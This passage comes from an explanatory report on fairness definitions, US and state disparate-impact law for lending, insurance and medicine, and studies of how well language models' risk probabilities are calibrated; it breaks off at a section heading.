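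Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings are compatible. In the data, from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. In the lending example, let p be a group's base rate, V the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted, and C the share of would-be defaulters whom the lender refuses. Then

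share of reliable borrowers refused = p / (1 − p) × (1 − V) / V × C

For group A this is (0.1/0.9) × (0.7/0.3) × 0.6, or 15.6%. For group B it is (0.2/0.8) × (0.7/0.3) × 0.9, or 52.5%. If V is the same in both groups but the base rates differ, the lender's two error rates cannot both be equal across the groups, wherever the threshold is set.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result that does not involve a threshold. They asked for calibration within groups and two further conditions: that people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and that people who do not have it also get the same average score in both. Call those averages x and y. In a calibrated group with base rate b, the average score of all members is b, so

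b = b × x + (1 − b) × y, which gives y / (1 − x) = b / (1 − b)

If x and y are the same in both groups, the base rates must be the same too, unless the score is perfect (x is 1 and y is 0). In the example, reliable borrowers have an average score of 8.9% in group A and 18.1% in group B.

Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that the conditions cannot all hold, even approximately, unless base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The result applies to any method of assigning probabilities, so replacing the software with loan officers would not avoid it.

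### What the theorems leave open

Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend one definition of fairness over another. The choice depends partly on what a high score leads to. Chouldechova analyzes cases in which a high score brings a stricter penalty, and notes that other tools use scores to decide who gets help. A reliable borrower is worse off if the score is too high, but a patient who needs a nurse is worse off if it is too low.

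Calibration is a weak safeguard if the lender uses little information, because a model that gives everyone the base rate is calibrated. If the lender gave all 1,000 people in group B the group's base rate of 20% as their score, it would refuse every one of them.

The theorems also assume that the recorded outcome is the right one. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues studied a score that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted health costs about equally well for Black and white patients, but Black patients were sicker at the same score because the health system had spent less on them. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. A hospital that tested only whether the cost predictions were calibrated would have missed the problem.

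Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed in 2018, is a stricter form of calibration. It requires estimates to match outcomes in every large enough group that an analyst can define from the data, including overlapping groups. Suppose 100 of the 600 people in group B with a score of 30% are recent immigrants with short credit histories, and only eight of them would default. The score is calibrated for group B as a whole, but the lender refuses these 100 people even though it would make money on them as a group. An algorithm finds such groups and corrects their estimates one group at a time, much like Roth and colleagues' method for reconciling two models. The algorithm needs enough outcomes in each group, and it does not remove the conflict between calibration and equal error rates.

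### Disparate impact

US law does not adopt any of these definitions outright. It distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, from disparate impact, where a neutral rule has unequal results. The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact claims in employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Courts usually examine such a claim in three steps:

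1. The person complaining shows that a practice has a disproportionate effect on a protected group.
2. The business shows that the practice serves a legitimate need.
3. The person complaining shows that a less discriminatory alternative would also serve that need.

For the first step, many lenders and insurers use the four-fifths ratio, a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted for hiring in 1978. The ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often, and a result below 0.8 is a warning. The lender in the example approves 40% of group B and 80% of group A, so its ratio is 0.5. The ratio does not account for sample size. If a lender approves eight of ten applicants from one group and six of ten from another, its ratio is 0.75, but one more approval in the second group would raise it to 0.875. With 100,000 applicants in each group, approval rates of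 80% and 66% would pass with a ratio of 0.825, although chance could not explain the gap.

Validation evidence matters most in the second step. If the lender can show that about 30% of people given a 30% risk of default do default, it has a good argument that refusing them serves a business need. The third step is to determine whether the lender could have used a better model.

Suppose the lender adds rent payments to the data. Among the 600 people in group B with a score of 30%, the new model identifies 200 reliable rent payers, 9% of whom would default. The lender approves them and expects to earn $10 on each loan. If nothing changes in group A, the four-fifths ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Among people in group B who would repay, the share refused falls from 52.5% to about 30%. The theorems rule out equal error rates here, but they do not determine the size of the gap.

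More often the fairer model is slightly less accurate. Developers can train hundreds of models that predict almost equally well but approve different people, and then compare the results for each group. Deciding how much accuracy a lender has to give up is hard. The law firm Relman Colfax monitored the online lender Upstart under an agreement with civil rights groups. When that work ended in 2024, the firm and Upstart had not agreed on whether an alternative model was good enough to adopt.

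### The 2026 change to Regulation B

From 1977 until July 2026, Regulation B recognized disparate impact, which it called the "effects test". A neutral practice that hit a protected group harder had to serve a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by less disparate means. Since July 21, 2026, the CFPB's text has stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for the effects test. A neutral criterion is still illegal if the lender designs or applies it as a proxy to intentionally favor or disfavor a protected group. For example, a lender may not use ZIP codes to keep out Black applicants, but if it uses them because they predict default, the effect on Black applicants no longer matters under Regulation B.

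The CFPB's main reason is the wording of the act, which bans discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate impact claims under laws that refer to the effects of an action, such as the Fair Housing Act's ban on practices that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The agency finds no such wording in the credit law and says the original rule rested only on committee reports. It also argues that fear of liability discourages new ways of lending and leads lenders to consider race when they design their policies, which raises constitutional concerns.

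About 64,500 people and organizations commented, and most opposed the change. They pointed out that the 1976 Senate report named *Griggs* as a guide, that agencies had for decades read the law to allow disparate impact claims, and that punitive damages under the act depend partly on how intentional a violation was, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB replied to the last point that intention comes in degrees. It had more difficulty explaining the Fair Housing Act's section on home loans, because the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under it even though the section does not mention effects. The agency answered that a related exemption in the same section implies such claims, and that the credit law contains nothing similar.

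Opponents also argued that disparate impact matters most for AI models, because intent is so hard to prove. Software that selects from thousands of variables may exclude a group without anyone intending it. The CFPB answered that liability could burden AI developers and users and hold back models that widen access to credit. Both effects are plausible, but only the opponents addressed the applicants whom a model wrongly refuses and who now have no claim under the regulation.

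Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) defends the rule as a disciplined return to the statute and rigorous evidence. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* warns lenders not to dismantle their fair lending programs, because courts, not the agency, decide what the act means, and borrowers can still bring disparate impact claims under it. The firm also reads the rule as a signal that lenders may keep estimating applicants' race to check their own results. The CFPB declined to confirm this when asked, saying that the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation, so lenders have less assurance than the firm suggests.

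The same rule also bars for-profit lenders from reserving special credit programs for people of a particular race, color, national origin or sex, which had been another way to respond to unequal results.

### Lawsuits and the remaining law

The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in federal court in Washington in May 2026 to overturn the rule. According to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, the alliance argues that the rule conflicts with the act, that the agency's cost-benefit analysis was inadequate, and that the agency's acting director had no authority to issue the rule. The alliance did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case.

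The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed another case in federal court in Massachusetts on October 29. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes it as widening the legal battle. The Legal Defense Fund and NCLC, a consumer law group, represent the plaintiffs, according to Rouzer (2026) in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Neither court appears to have ruled by early December.

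Mortgage lenders still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, although the federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its regulation on such claims. For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, the legal test now depends mainly on state law. The National Consumer Law Center lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong statutes. A lender that operates nationally therefore has a reason to check its scores for unequal results.

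### New Jersey's rule

New Jersey added disparate impact to its regulations on December 15, 2025. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025) cover practices that "actually or predictably" have a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group. A person can challenge a policy once a business approves or announces it, so a lender could face a claim over a new score before using it.

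For home loans, the lender must show that the practice is necessary for a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest and that no less discriminatory alternative exists. In areas such as employment and contracting, the person complaining must show that there is a less discriminatory alternative. According to Mayer Brown (2026), the state justified the heavier burden on lenders partly on the grounds that claimants can see little of lenders' standards and automated tools.

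Jaworski and Bernstein (2026), in *N.J. Attorney General Preserves Disparate Impact Theory of Lending Discrimination for Borrowers*, object that this makes lenders prove a negative. In their example, a lender refuses home loans below $75,000 because it loses money on them. The policy may exclude more minority applicants, because they may live where homes cost less, and the lender would have to show that no fairer policy would keep it profitable. But the rule lets a lender meet the burden by identifying the options it considered and explaining its choice. A lender that compared three scores before buying one, and recorded each score's results by group, would already have much of that evidence.

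A lender also cannot escape liability by blaming its supplier. It must take reasonable steps to ensure that a product it buys complies with the law, and it may be liable even if it takes those steps. The state says the rule covers automated tools in both lending and employment. Under its 2025 guidance, whether a business tested a tool for bias or evaluated alternatives can count as evidence.

The Mortgage Bankers Association sued on September 3, 2026, to block New Jersey's disparate-impact rule. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports that the association claims the rule violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection and that federal law overrides it. The association says the rule lets claimants rely on national or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and doesn't require them to show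 that a gap is large or statistically significant. It argues that the safest way to comply would be to make race-conscious decisions, which federal law forbids.

That argument is strong against separate thresholds for each group. It is weaker against using the rent data in the example, because the lender would assess every applicant by the same rule and have a commercial reason to adopt it. Choosing one of two equally accurate models because it approves more people from group B falls between these two cases, and the courts have not settled whether a lender may do that.

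### Insurance in Colorado and New York

Colorado's 2021 law SB 21-169 goes further than the traditional requirement that insurance price differences reflect expected costs. It covers insurers' use of external consumer data, such as credit information or purchasing habits, and of models that rely on such data. Under the law, insurers discriminate unfairly if this use correlates with race or another protected characteristic and produces a disproportionately negative outcome that exceeds the reasonable correlation with losses and costs. An insurer can therefore still use a calibrated model to justify some difference between groups, but it has to show that the difference is no larger than the losses warrant.

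Colorado first required life insurers to set up governance for these models, and in October 2025 it extended that duty to car and health insurers. A 2023 draft rule describes how life insurers would have to test outcomes, but the state does not appear to have finalized it.

Because life insurers mostly do not know their applicants' race, the draft has them estimate it from first names, surnames and addresses, combined using Bayes's rule. Suppose that, in census data, 40% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B, and that members of group B are three times as likely as others to live in the applicant's neighborhood. The odds that the applicant belongs to group B are then 0.4/0.6 × 3, or 2 to 1, which is a probability of 67%.

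The insurer would next compare approval rates between the estimated groups, after allowing for factors such as age, sex, tobacco use and the type of policy. A statistically significant gap of at least five percentage points, such as adjusted rates of 90% and 83%, would require the insurer to examine which external data were responsible. A 5% difference in the premium per $1,000 of cover would require the same examination.

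In a July 2024 circular letter, New York's insurance regulator said it expects insurers to assess AI systems and external data before using them and regularly afterwards. The steps closely follow the disparate impact test. An insurer that finds a disproportionate effect should look for a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation, and then search for a less discriminatory variable or method. The regulator suggests several measures, including the ratio of approval rates between groups, but sets no passing threshold.

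### Medicine and Section 1557

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programs that receive federal money, including almost every American hospital. A 2024 rule applies it to "patient care decision support tools", from AI software to paper flowcharts. Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each.

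The provision appears to remain in force, although a federal court struck down the rule's gender identity provisions in October 2025 and the White House has told agencies to drop disparate impact wherever possible. The hospital's task will become harder when federal certification stops requiring suppliers of records software to list facts about their predictive tools. Even with a list of inputs, a hospital that searched only for tools that use race would have missed the cost-based score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, which did not use it.

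Doctors had begun to remove race from some equations before the rule. The standard American formula for kidney function from 2009 multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients. This raised a result of 18 to about 21, but patients can generally start accumulating waiting time for a transplant only at 20 or below, so a Black patient could wait longer than a white patient with the same blood test. American laboratories began to adopt a formula without race in 2021. Transplant centers later had to correct the waiting times of affected Black patients, and by early 2024 more than 14,000 had received credit for an average of about two more years of waiting.

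In its developers' comparison with direct measurements, the new formula still typically put kidney function 3.6 points too low for Black patients and 3.9 points too high for others. The old formula had been 3.7 points too high for Black patients and 0.5 too high for others. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, made the estimates more accurate and narrowed the difference between groups, much as the rent data did for the lender.

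The American Heart Association made a similar change in 2023 with PREVENT, a set of equations for cardiovascular risk that leaves out race. Its predecessor had separate equations for Black and white patients. PREVENT also gives much lower estimates overall. In one study of American adults aged 40 to 75, the average ten-year risk was 4.3%, compared with 8.0% under the old equations. A hospital that switched but kept its old treatment threshold would offer statins to far fewer people of every race, so it needs to review the threshold too. In Britain, QRISK3 still gives South Asian patients higher estimates, which can qualify them for treatment earlier.

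### Testing without group data

A firm cannot compare groups if it does not know who belongs to them. Regulation B requires mortgage lenders to ask about race and sex, but generally forbids these questions for most other consumer loans. A credit card company therefore has to estimate race from names and addresses, as in Colorado's draft.

Errors in those estimates distort the result. Suppose the lender's two groups are equal in size and its method misclassifies 20% of each. The lender would measure approval rates of 72% and 48% instead of 80% and 40%, and a ratio of 0.67 instead of 0.5. This calculation assumes the errors are random. If the group B members the method misclassifies mostly live in wealthy areas, and may also have better credit, the measured gap can be too large.

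*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* warns that comparing groups of different sizes can mislead. Even if a 5% estimate is exactly right, the observed default rate will typically differ from it by nearly two percentage points among 100 borrowers, but by less than 0.2 points among 10,000. A measure that adds up such gaps, like the expected calibration error, makes the estimates look less accurate for the smaller group even when they are not. Confidence intervals for each group help avoid this mistake.

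A lender without group data can still change the name on an application, or clues to the applicant's age, and compare the estimates. This test suits general language models, which can infer ethnicity from a name and have shown ethnic bias in some tests of loan decisions. However, it detects only differences in treatment, so the two-value score in the example would pass.

EU law prohibits indirect discrimination (a concept close to disparate impact) by race and sex in access to goods and services, but data protection law makes some kinds of discrimination harder to test for. The GDPR treats ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation as special categories of data, which firms may process only on narrow grounds. Sex and age are not special categories, so a lender can more easily test for differences between men and women.

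The AI Act originally allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use special categories of data to detect and correct bias. Amendments that took effect in the summer of 2026 extend this permission to AI models and systems more widely, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The amendments do not require anyone to look for bias. The processing must be strictly necessary, and a firm must first consider whether other data or synthetic data would do. It must then pseudonymize the sensitive data, restrict access and further sharing, and delete it in time.

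British law permits firms to process data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality of treatment, subject to safeguards. To monitor treatment by ethnicity, a British or European lender that has never recorded its customers' ethnicity still has to ask them for it, and the customers who answer may differ from those who don't.

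## How good are the probabilities that general language models give?

General language models often rank people by risk about as well as a simple statistical model does, but the percentages they give can be far from the observed frequencies. Most of the evidence comes from studies in which researchers describe people from an existing dataset with recorded outcomes, ask a model for the probability of an outcome, and compare its answers with what happened. Most of these studies test zero-shot prediction, in which researchers give the model no past cases with outcomes.

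### Income in the US census

Cruz and colleagues ran a large early test of this kind in 2024. They gave 17 models descriptions of people from a 2018 census survey and asked about five outcomes. The main one was whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, judged from ten facts such as age, sex and place of birth. They tested the models on 160,000 people and fitted two conventional models to 1.5 million others for comparison. Some of the results:

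| Model | Calibration error, token probability | AUC, token probability | Calibration error, stated probability | AUC, stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (tuned) | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| Mixtral 8x22B (tuned) | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| Mixtral 8x22B (base) | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 70B (tuned) | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 70B (base) | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.82 |

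The fitted logistic regression had a calibration error of 0.03 and an AUC of 0.79. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, had 0.00 and 0.90. Most of the language models ranked people better than the logistic regression did, but none was nearly as well calibrated when the researchers used token probabilities.

"Tuned" models have had instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests, and "base" models have not. Tuning had opposite effects on the two kinds of probability. The token probabilities of base models clustered around 50%, while those of tuned models were often close to 0 or 100%. On average, the base version of Llama 3 70B was underconfident by 7 percentage points, and the tuned version was overconfident by 22. In another experiment, with Mixtral 8x7B, the tuned version's estimates remained much more spread out than the base version's even when the only information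 provided was a person's place of birth and race, which are not enough to predict income well.

Tuning generally improved the calibration of stated probabilities. GPT-4o mini's calibration error fell from 0.24 to 0.05 when it wrote a number instead of choosing between two letters, though it ranked cases slightly less well. A buyer could therefore accept or reject the same model depending on how its testers asked the question.

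Larger models ranked people better but were not reliably better calibrated. For each of the five outcomes, at least one model was very well calibrated, but not always the same one.

### From one task to the next

*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) examines how far a good result on one task carries over to others. The researchers used 31 datasets from fields such as finance, medicine and transport, with up to 1,000 cases from each. They asked the models to predict each dataset's usual outcome and also other columns, which they hid one at a time, making 316 tasks in all.

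GPT-4o mini had a median AUC of 0.72 and a median calibration error of 0.24, compared with 0.71 and 0.17 for Llama 3.1 8B. AUC varied by task, from no better than chance to above 0.9. GPT-4o, the largest of the four models tested, had a median AUC of 0.82.

Only 19% of the variance in GPT-4o mini's AUC was between datasets, and 81% was between tasks within the same dataset. A hospital that finds a model predicts readmissions well has therefore learned little about how well it predicts deaths, even for the same patients. Part of this variation arises because some outcomes are harder for any model to predict. To adjust for this, Ren and colleagues divided each AUC by that of a fitted XGBoost model, and 53% of the variance was then between datasets. Language models do seem to perform better on some subjects than others after accounting for difficulty, but a buyer needs outcome data to work out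 how hard its own task is.

Ren and colleagues found that asking a model how well it expected to do was an unreliable guide to its performance. The spread of its estimates was more useful, because a common failure is to give almost everyone the same number. They suggest using such checks to choose which tasks to investigate, but do not recommend skipping tests against real outcomes when the stakes are high. They also found that estimates near 0% or 100% tended to be right more often than those in the middle, especially on tasks where the model already ranked cases well.

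### Loan defaults

AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, used data on about 396,000 loans that the online lender LendingClub made between 2007 and 2016 to test language models. About 20% of the borrowers defaulted. The researchers fitted LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, to 80% of the loans and kept the rest for testing. They gave three small open language models the same 21 facts about each test loan and asked for the probability of full repayment.

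| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| LightGBM, fitted to the lender's loans | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.61 |
| LightGBM and Gemma 2 9B combined | 0.70 |

The language models' estimates contained some information about credit risk, but adding the best model's estimates to the fitted model made the ranking worse. The task was also easier than it looks, because the 21 facts included LendingClub's grade for the loan and the interest rate it charged, so a model could partly succeed by repeating the lender's judgment.

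AlMarri and colleagues report ranking power but not calibration. Even a model fitted to past loans can be poorly calibrated. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) fitted an elaborate model to 32,581 loan applications. Its AUC was 0.954, but its calibration error was 0.117, more than twice the limit they had set. They attribute this partly to a training method that improves ranking but distorts the probability scale.

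All three language models in the LendingClub test are from 2024. Later models may well do better, but a lender cannot infer how much better from their progress in mathematics or programming.

### Do the stated reasons match the estimate?

US lenders must tell refused applicants the actual reasons for the refusal. AlMarri and colleagues checked whether the models' explanations would meet that standard. For 250 loans, they used SHAP, a method that replaces facts about a case with typical values and records how the estimate changes. This took about 440 questions to the model per loan. They also asked each model directly whether a given fact helps or hurts an applicant.

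The answers often agreed with the measurements. One exception was Gemma 2 9B's answer that a high ratio of debt to income makes repayment less likely. In the SHAP results, high ratios raised the model's estimate of the probability of repayment. A lender using this model could therefore give a refused applicant a sensible-sounding but false reason, that their debts were too high.

The language models also weighted the facts differently from LightGBM. The loan's grade affected Gemma's estimates about six times as much as LightGBM's, while the loan's length hardly affected Gemma's. A higher interest rate went with a lower estimated chance of repayment in all three language models, but with a higher one in LightGBM. The language models' estimates probably reflected general beliefs about credit, which may not fit one lender's loans.

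Pratama and Tseng used a language model only to explain their fitted model's score. They gave Phi-2, a small model, the main factors with their direction and size, and told it to explain them in plain English. One applicant had an income of $92,000 and wanted to borrow the same amount, and the fitted model put the chance of default at 94%. Phi-2 wrote that the applicant's age, income and plan to start a business raised the risk, but according to the attributions, all three had lowered it. It also left out the size of the loan, which was by far the largest factor.

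This is one audited case with a weak model, and Pratama and Tseng stress that it does not establish a failure rate. SHAP, the method used to check the model's reasons, was also imperfect. It shared eight of its ten most important factors with LIME, another common method, but the two ranked them quite differently. Income's effect was nearly as likely to be up as down from one applicant to the next. A lender that checks a language model's reasons against such a method can catch gross errors like this one, but a close match would not prove that the reasons are right.

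### Differences between groups

Cruz and colleagues compared calibration by race. On average, the tuned version of Mixtral 8x22B estimated a Black person's chance of having a high income 17 percentage points lower than that of an Asian person with the same true chance. The difference was 13 points for the tuned version of Yi 34B. The other models showed no such striking differences, and some base models erred in the opposite direction. A lender therefore has to test the particular model it plans to use.

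*Accept or Deny?* (Azime, Kanubala and colleagues, 2025) tested ten open models on loan applications from Ghana, Germany and the United States and compared the results for men and women. Among German applicants labelled creditworthy in the data, FinMA-7B-full, a model trained for finance, approved men and women at rates 16 percentage points apart. Gemma 2 27B had a gap of 17 points in the US data. A fitted logistic regression had gaps of 8 points in Germany and 1 point in the United States.

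These figures are weak evidence of bias, because the test sets contained only about 120 to 290 applicants each. A baseline that approved people at random had gaps of 38 points in the German data and 35 points in the US data. Small gaps are also weak evidence of fairness. Llama 3 8B showed almost no gap, but Azime and colleagues note that the models frequently approved or refused everyone, which eliminates the gap but makes a model useless for choosing between applicants.

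With data in the default format, none of the ten models beat logistic regression. Giving the models up to eight past cases improved their decisions but sometimes widened the gap between men and women by more than 10 points.

### Deaths and readmissions

Research on medical risk has mostly measured ranking. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, observe that the great majority of studies of clinical language models pay little attention to calibration. An exception is a test that Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, published in October 2026. They turned hospital records from MIMIC-IV, a research database from Boston, into text and read off the token probabilities of several open models. They also fitted XGBoost to up to 1,000 patients from the same database. These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B, a general model small enough to run on a laptop:

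| Outcome | Patients with the outcome | Qwen AUC | Qwen calibration error | XGBoost AUC | XGBoost calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 2.6% | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 20.5% | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.05 |
| Stay of more than seven days | 22.9% | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| Emergency patient admitted, predicted at triage | 37.9% | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.04 |
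| Emergency patient admitted, predicted after two hours | 44.9% | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.04 |

Qwen ranked patients by their risk of death as well as the fitted model did, even though it had seen no local outcomes, but its estimates were far too high. A hospital that sent a nurse to every patient whose estimated risk was above 10% would probably have sent one to most of its patients. The fitted model predicted admissions and long stays better, perhaps because these depend more on how a particular hospital works.

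The same model was fairly well calibrated on medical exam questions, with a calibration error of about 0.05. On those questions, the probability expresses how sure the model is that its answer is right. Estimating a patient's chance of dying also requires knowing how often similar patients die, and a model can be good at judging its own knowledge without knowing that frequency. A supplier's evidence that its model is well calibrated on exam questions therefore does not show that its probabilities for patients are well calibrated.

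Comparing only calibration errors would also mislead a hospital. A smaller version, Qwen3.5-2B, had a calibration error of only 0.02 for deaths, but its AUC was 0.71. It presumably gave nearly everyone a low risk. For readmissions, it ranked patients no better than chance.

Lee and colleagues mainly presented their own model, MedJev. It had an AUC of 0.93 for predicting deaths, but its estimates averaged 31%, still about twelve times the observed rate. They had adapted it on clinical notes from the same database as the test patients, so its results are a less reliable guide to how a general model would perform elsewhere.

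A much larger model still trailed fitted models in *TRIAGE* (2026), a study of repeated measurements such as blood pressure and laboratory results. *TRIAGE* compares models by the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of ranking that gives more weight to false alarms when the outcome is rare. On this measure, GPT-5.1 was 7 points behind a specialized fitted model on one dataset and 47 points behind on another. The calibration error of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, averaged 0.24. Neither study covers the strongest models on sale in December 2026.

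### Public events

Language models have done best at forecasting public events such as elections, prices and sports results, where they can draw on a large written record. ForecastBench, an ongoing benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. It uses a Brier score adjusted for question difficulty, and lower scores are better.

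In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081 (lower is better). The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* later projected that models would match the superforecasters around November 2026. They seem to have done so sooner, since the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several systems now do about as well as the superforecasters. Some of these systems combine commercial language models with models trained specially for forecasting.

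The main weakness of the comparison is that the superforecasters last made predictions for it in 2024. The institute extrapolates from those predictions, acknowledges that this grows less reliable over time, and planned to collect new human predictions in the fall of 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that every claim of parity compares improving models with human performance at a fixed point in the past. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) adds that, in the spring of 2026, superforecasters were still clearly ahead on questions from prediction markets, with a Brier score of about 0.039 against 0.059 for the best AI.

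On those questions ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, which is itself a probability estimate. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated in August that 442 of the 527 entrants tested had scored worse than the price they were given, and so would have done better by copying it. None had clearly beaten it, after allowing for the chance that some of so many entrants would do so by luck. A loan officer has no such price to give the model, since nobody trades on whether a particular applicant will default.

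Without prices or web searches, the models do much worse. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and no other information. On the more recent questions, four Claude models from 2025 had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. Forecasting the base rate for every question would have scored about 0.216. The Claude models therefore scored only 0.11 to 0.15 on a scale where 0 is no better than the base rate and 1 is perfect. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the base rate was calculated from the outcomes and no forecaster could have known it exactly. But a bank usually knows its own default rate, so a model that improves on it this little would be of little use.

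ForecastBench is good evidence that an AI system with access to current information can give useful probabilities. It is weaker evidence that such a system can do so for borrowers, patients and policyholders, whose outcomes depend on private facts that it cannot find by searching. None of the studies of individuals described above focuses on insurance claims or savings plans, so insurers and advisers have to extrapolate even further.

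### Estimating a rate from comparable cases

The most favorable results come from *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026). The Delphi method asks a panel of experts for estimates, shows them a summary of one another's reasons, and lets them revise. Lorenz and Fritz replaced the experts with a language model playing five specialists. They tested calibration on quantities with known answers, the success rates of AI agents on three sets of cybersecurity tasks. They hid one agent's rate, showed the panel the other agents' rates with descriptions of the agents and tasks, and averaged the five estimates of the hidden rate from a single round.

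GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had calibration errors of 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. Their estimates differed from the true rates by about 5 or 6 points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents. Two open models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, did about equally well.

In lending, the equivalent would be to show a model the default rates of 19 groups of borrowers and ask for the rate of a similar twentieth group. This is much easier than estimating one applicant's chance of default from scratch, because the model can infer roughly what scale to use from the other groups' rates.

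The results also depended on the model recognizing the agents. When Lorenz and Fritz withheld the names of the agents and tasks, the estimates no longer followed the true rates, and on two of the three task sets the correlation became negative. A negative correlation is expected if the model guesses near the average of the visible rates, because hiding a high rate lowers that average. A model similarly does not recognize a lender's borrowers, although their files contain more information about them than an anonymous label does.

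The panel also gave a plausible range for each estimate. These ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the task set, so a credit committee should not treat such a range as a safety margin.

### Wrong base rates

Much of Qwen3.5-9B's miscalibration on the hospital data seems to have a simple cause, which is that its estimates barely reflected how common each outcome was. If the estimates were too high throughout, the average estimate for each outcome equals the observed frequency plus the calibration error. The averages would then be about 45% for death in hospital, 58% for readmission and for a long stay, and 59% or 60% for the two predictions of admission, while the true frequencies ranged from 2.6% to 44.9%. The model could apparently still distinguish higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones.

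Ren and colleagues saw the same pattern across many datasets. On many tasks, the calibration curve lay entirely above or below the diagonal, so the estimates were consistently too low or too high. They contrast this with the overconfidence that Cruz and colleagues reported, where estimates were too extreme at both ends. The two findings may be compatible. About 37% of the people in the census test had high incomes, so estimates could err noticeably in both directions, whereas there is hardly any room to guess too low when only 2.6% of patients die.

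*Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction* (Nan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that language models compare or rank cases more reliably than they estimate absolute probabilities. This would explain why a model can have a good AUC but give inaccurate probabilities. If the error is one of scale, a buyer with outcome data can correct it by recalibration.

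### Wording and repeated questions

A fitted model has fixed inputs, but a language model's estimate can change with how the user presents the facts or phrases the question. Nan and colleagues cite a study in which models gave conflicting answers when asked whether an event would happen and then whether it would not. For example, a model might put an applicant's chance of default at 12% and their chance of repayment at 80%. The second answer implies a 20% chance of default, so a lender that rejects applicants above 15% would accept this one on the first answer and reject them on the second.

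Layout can also change both the accuracy of decisions and the gaps between men and women, as Azime and colleagues found when they presented the same applications as lists of fields, as sentences and as web page code. More natural sentences helped only sometimes. According to Nan and colleagues, a model may overestimate a person's risk of disease merely because the description marks some items as "unknown".

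Estimates sometimes go wrong because the question is unclear. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated a study of ransomware attacks, their AI panel's estimates differed systematically from those of human experts. The panel's written reasons showed that the question left unclear what to assume, and the estimates became consistent after Lorenz and Fritz reworded it.

The estimate can also vary when a model is asked the same question more than once. Only some suppliers let users switch off the randomness in the model's choice of words. Suppose that a model's estimates of one applicant's chance of default average 9%, with a standard deviation of two percentage points, and that the lender refuses anyone above 10%. A lender that asks once will refuse this applicant about 31% of the time. One that averages 16 answers will refuse about 2% of the time. Averaging reduces the random variation but not any consistent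 error, so if the true chance is 13%, the lender that averages will wrongly accept the applicant almost every time.

### New versions

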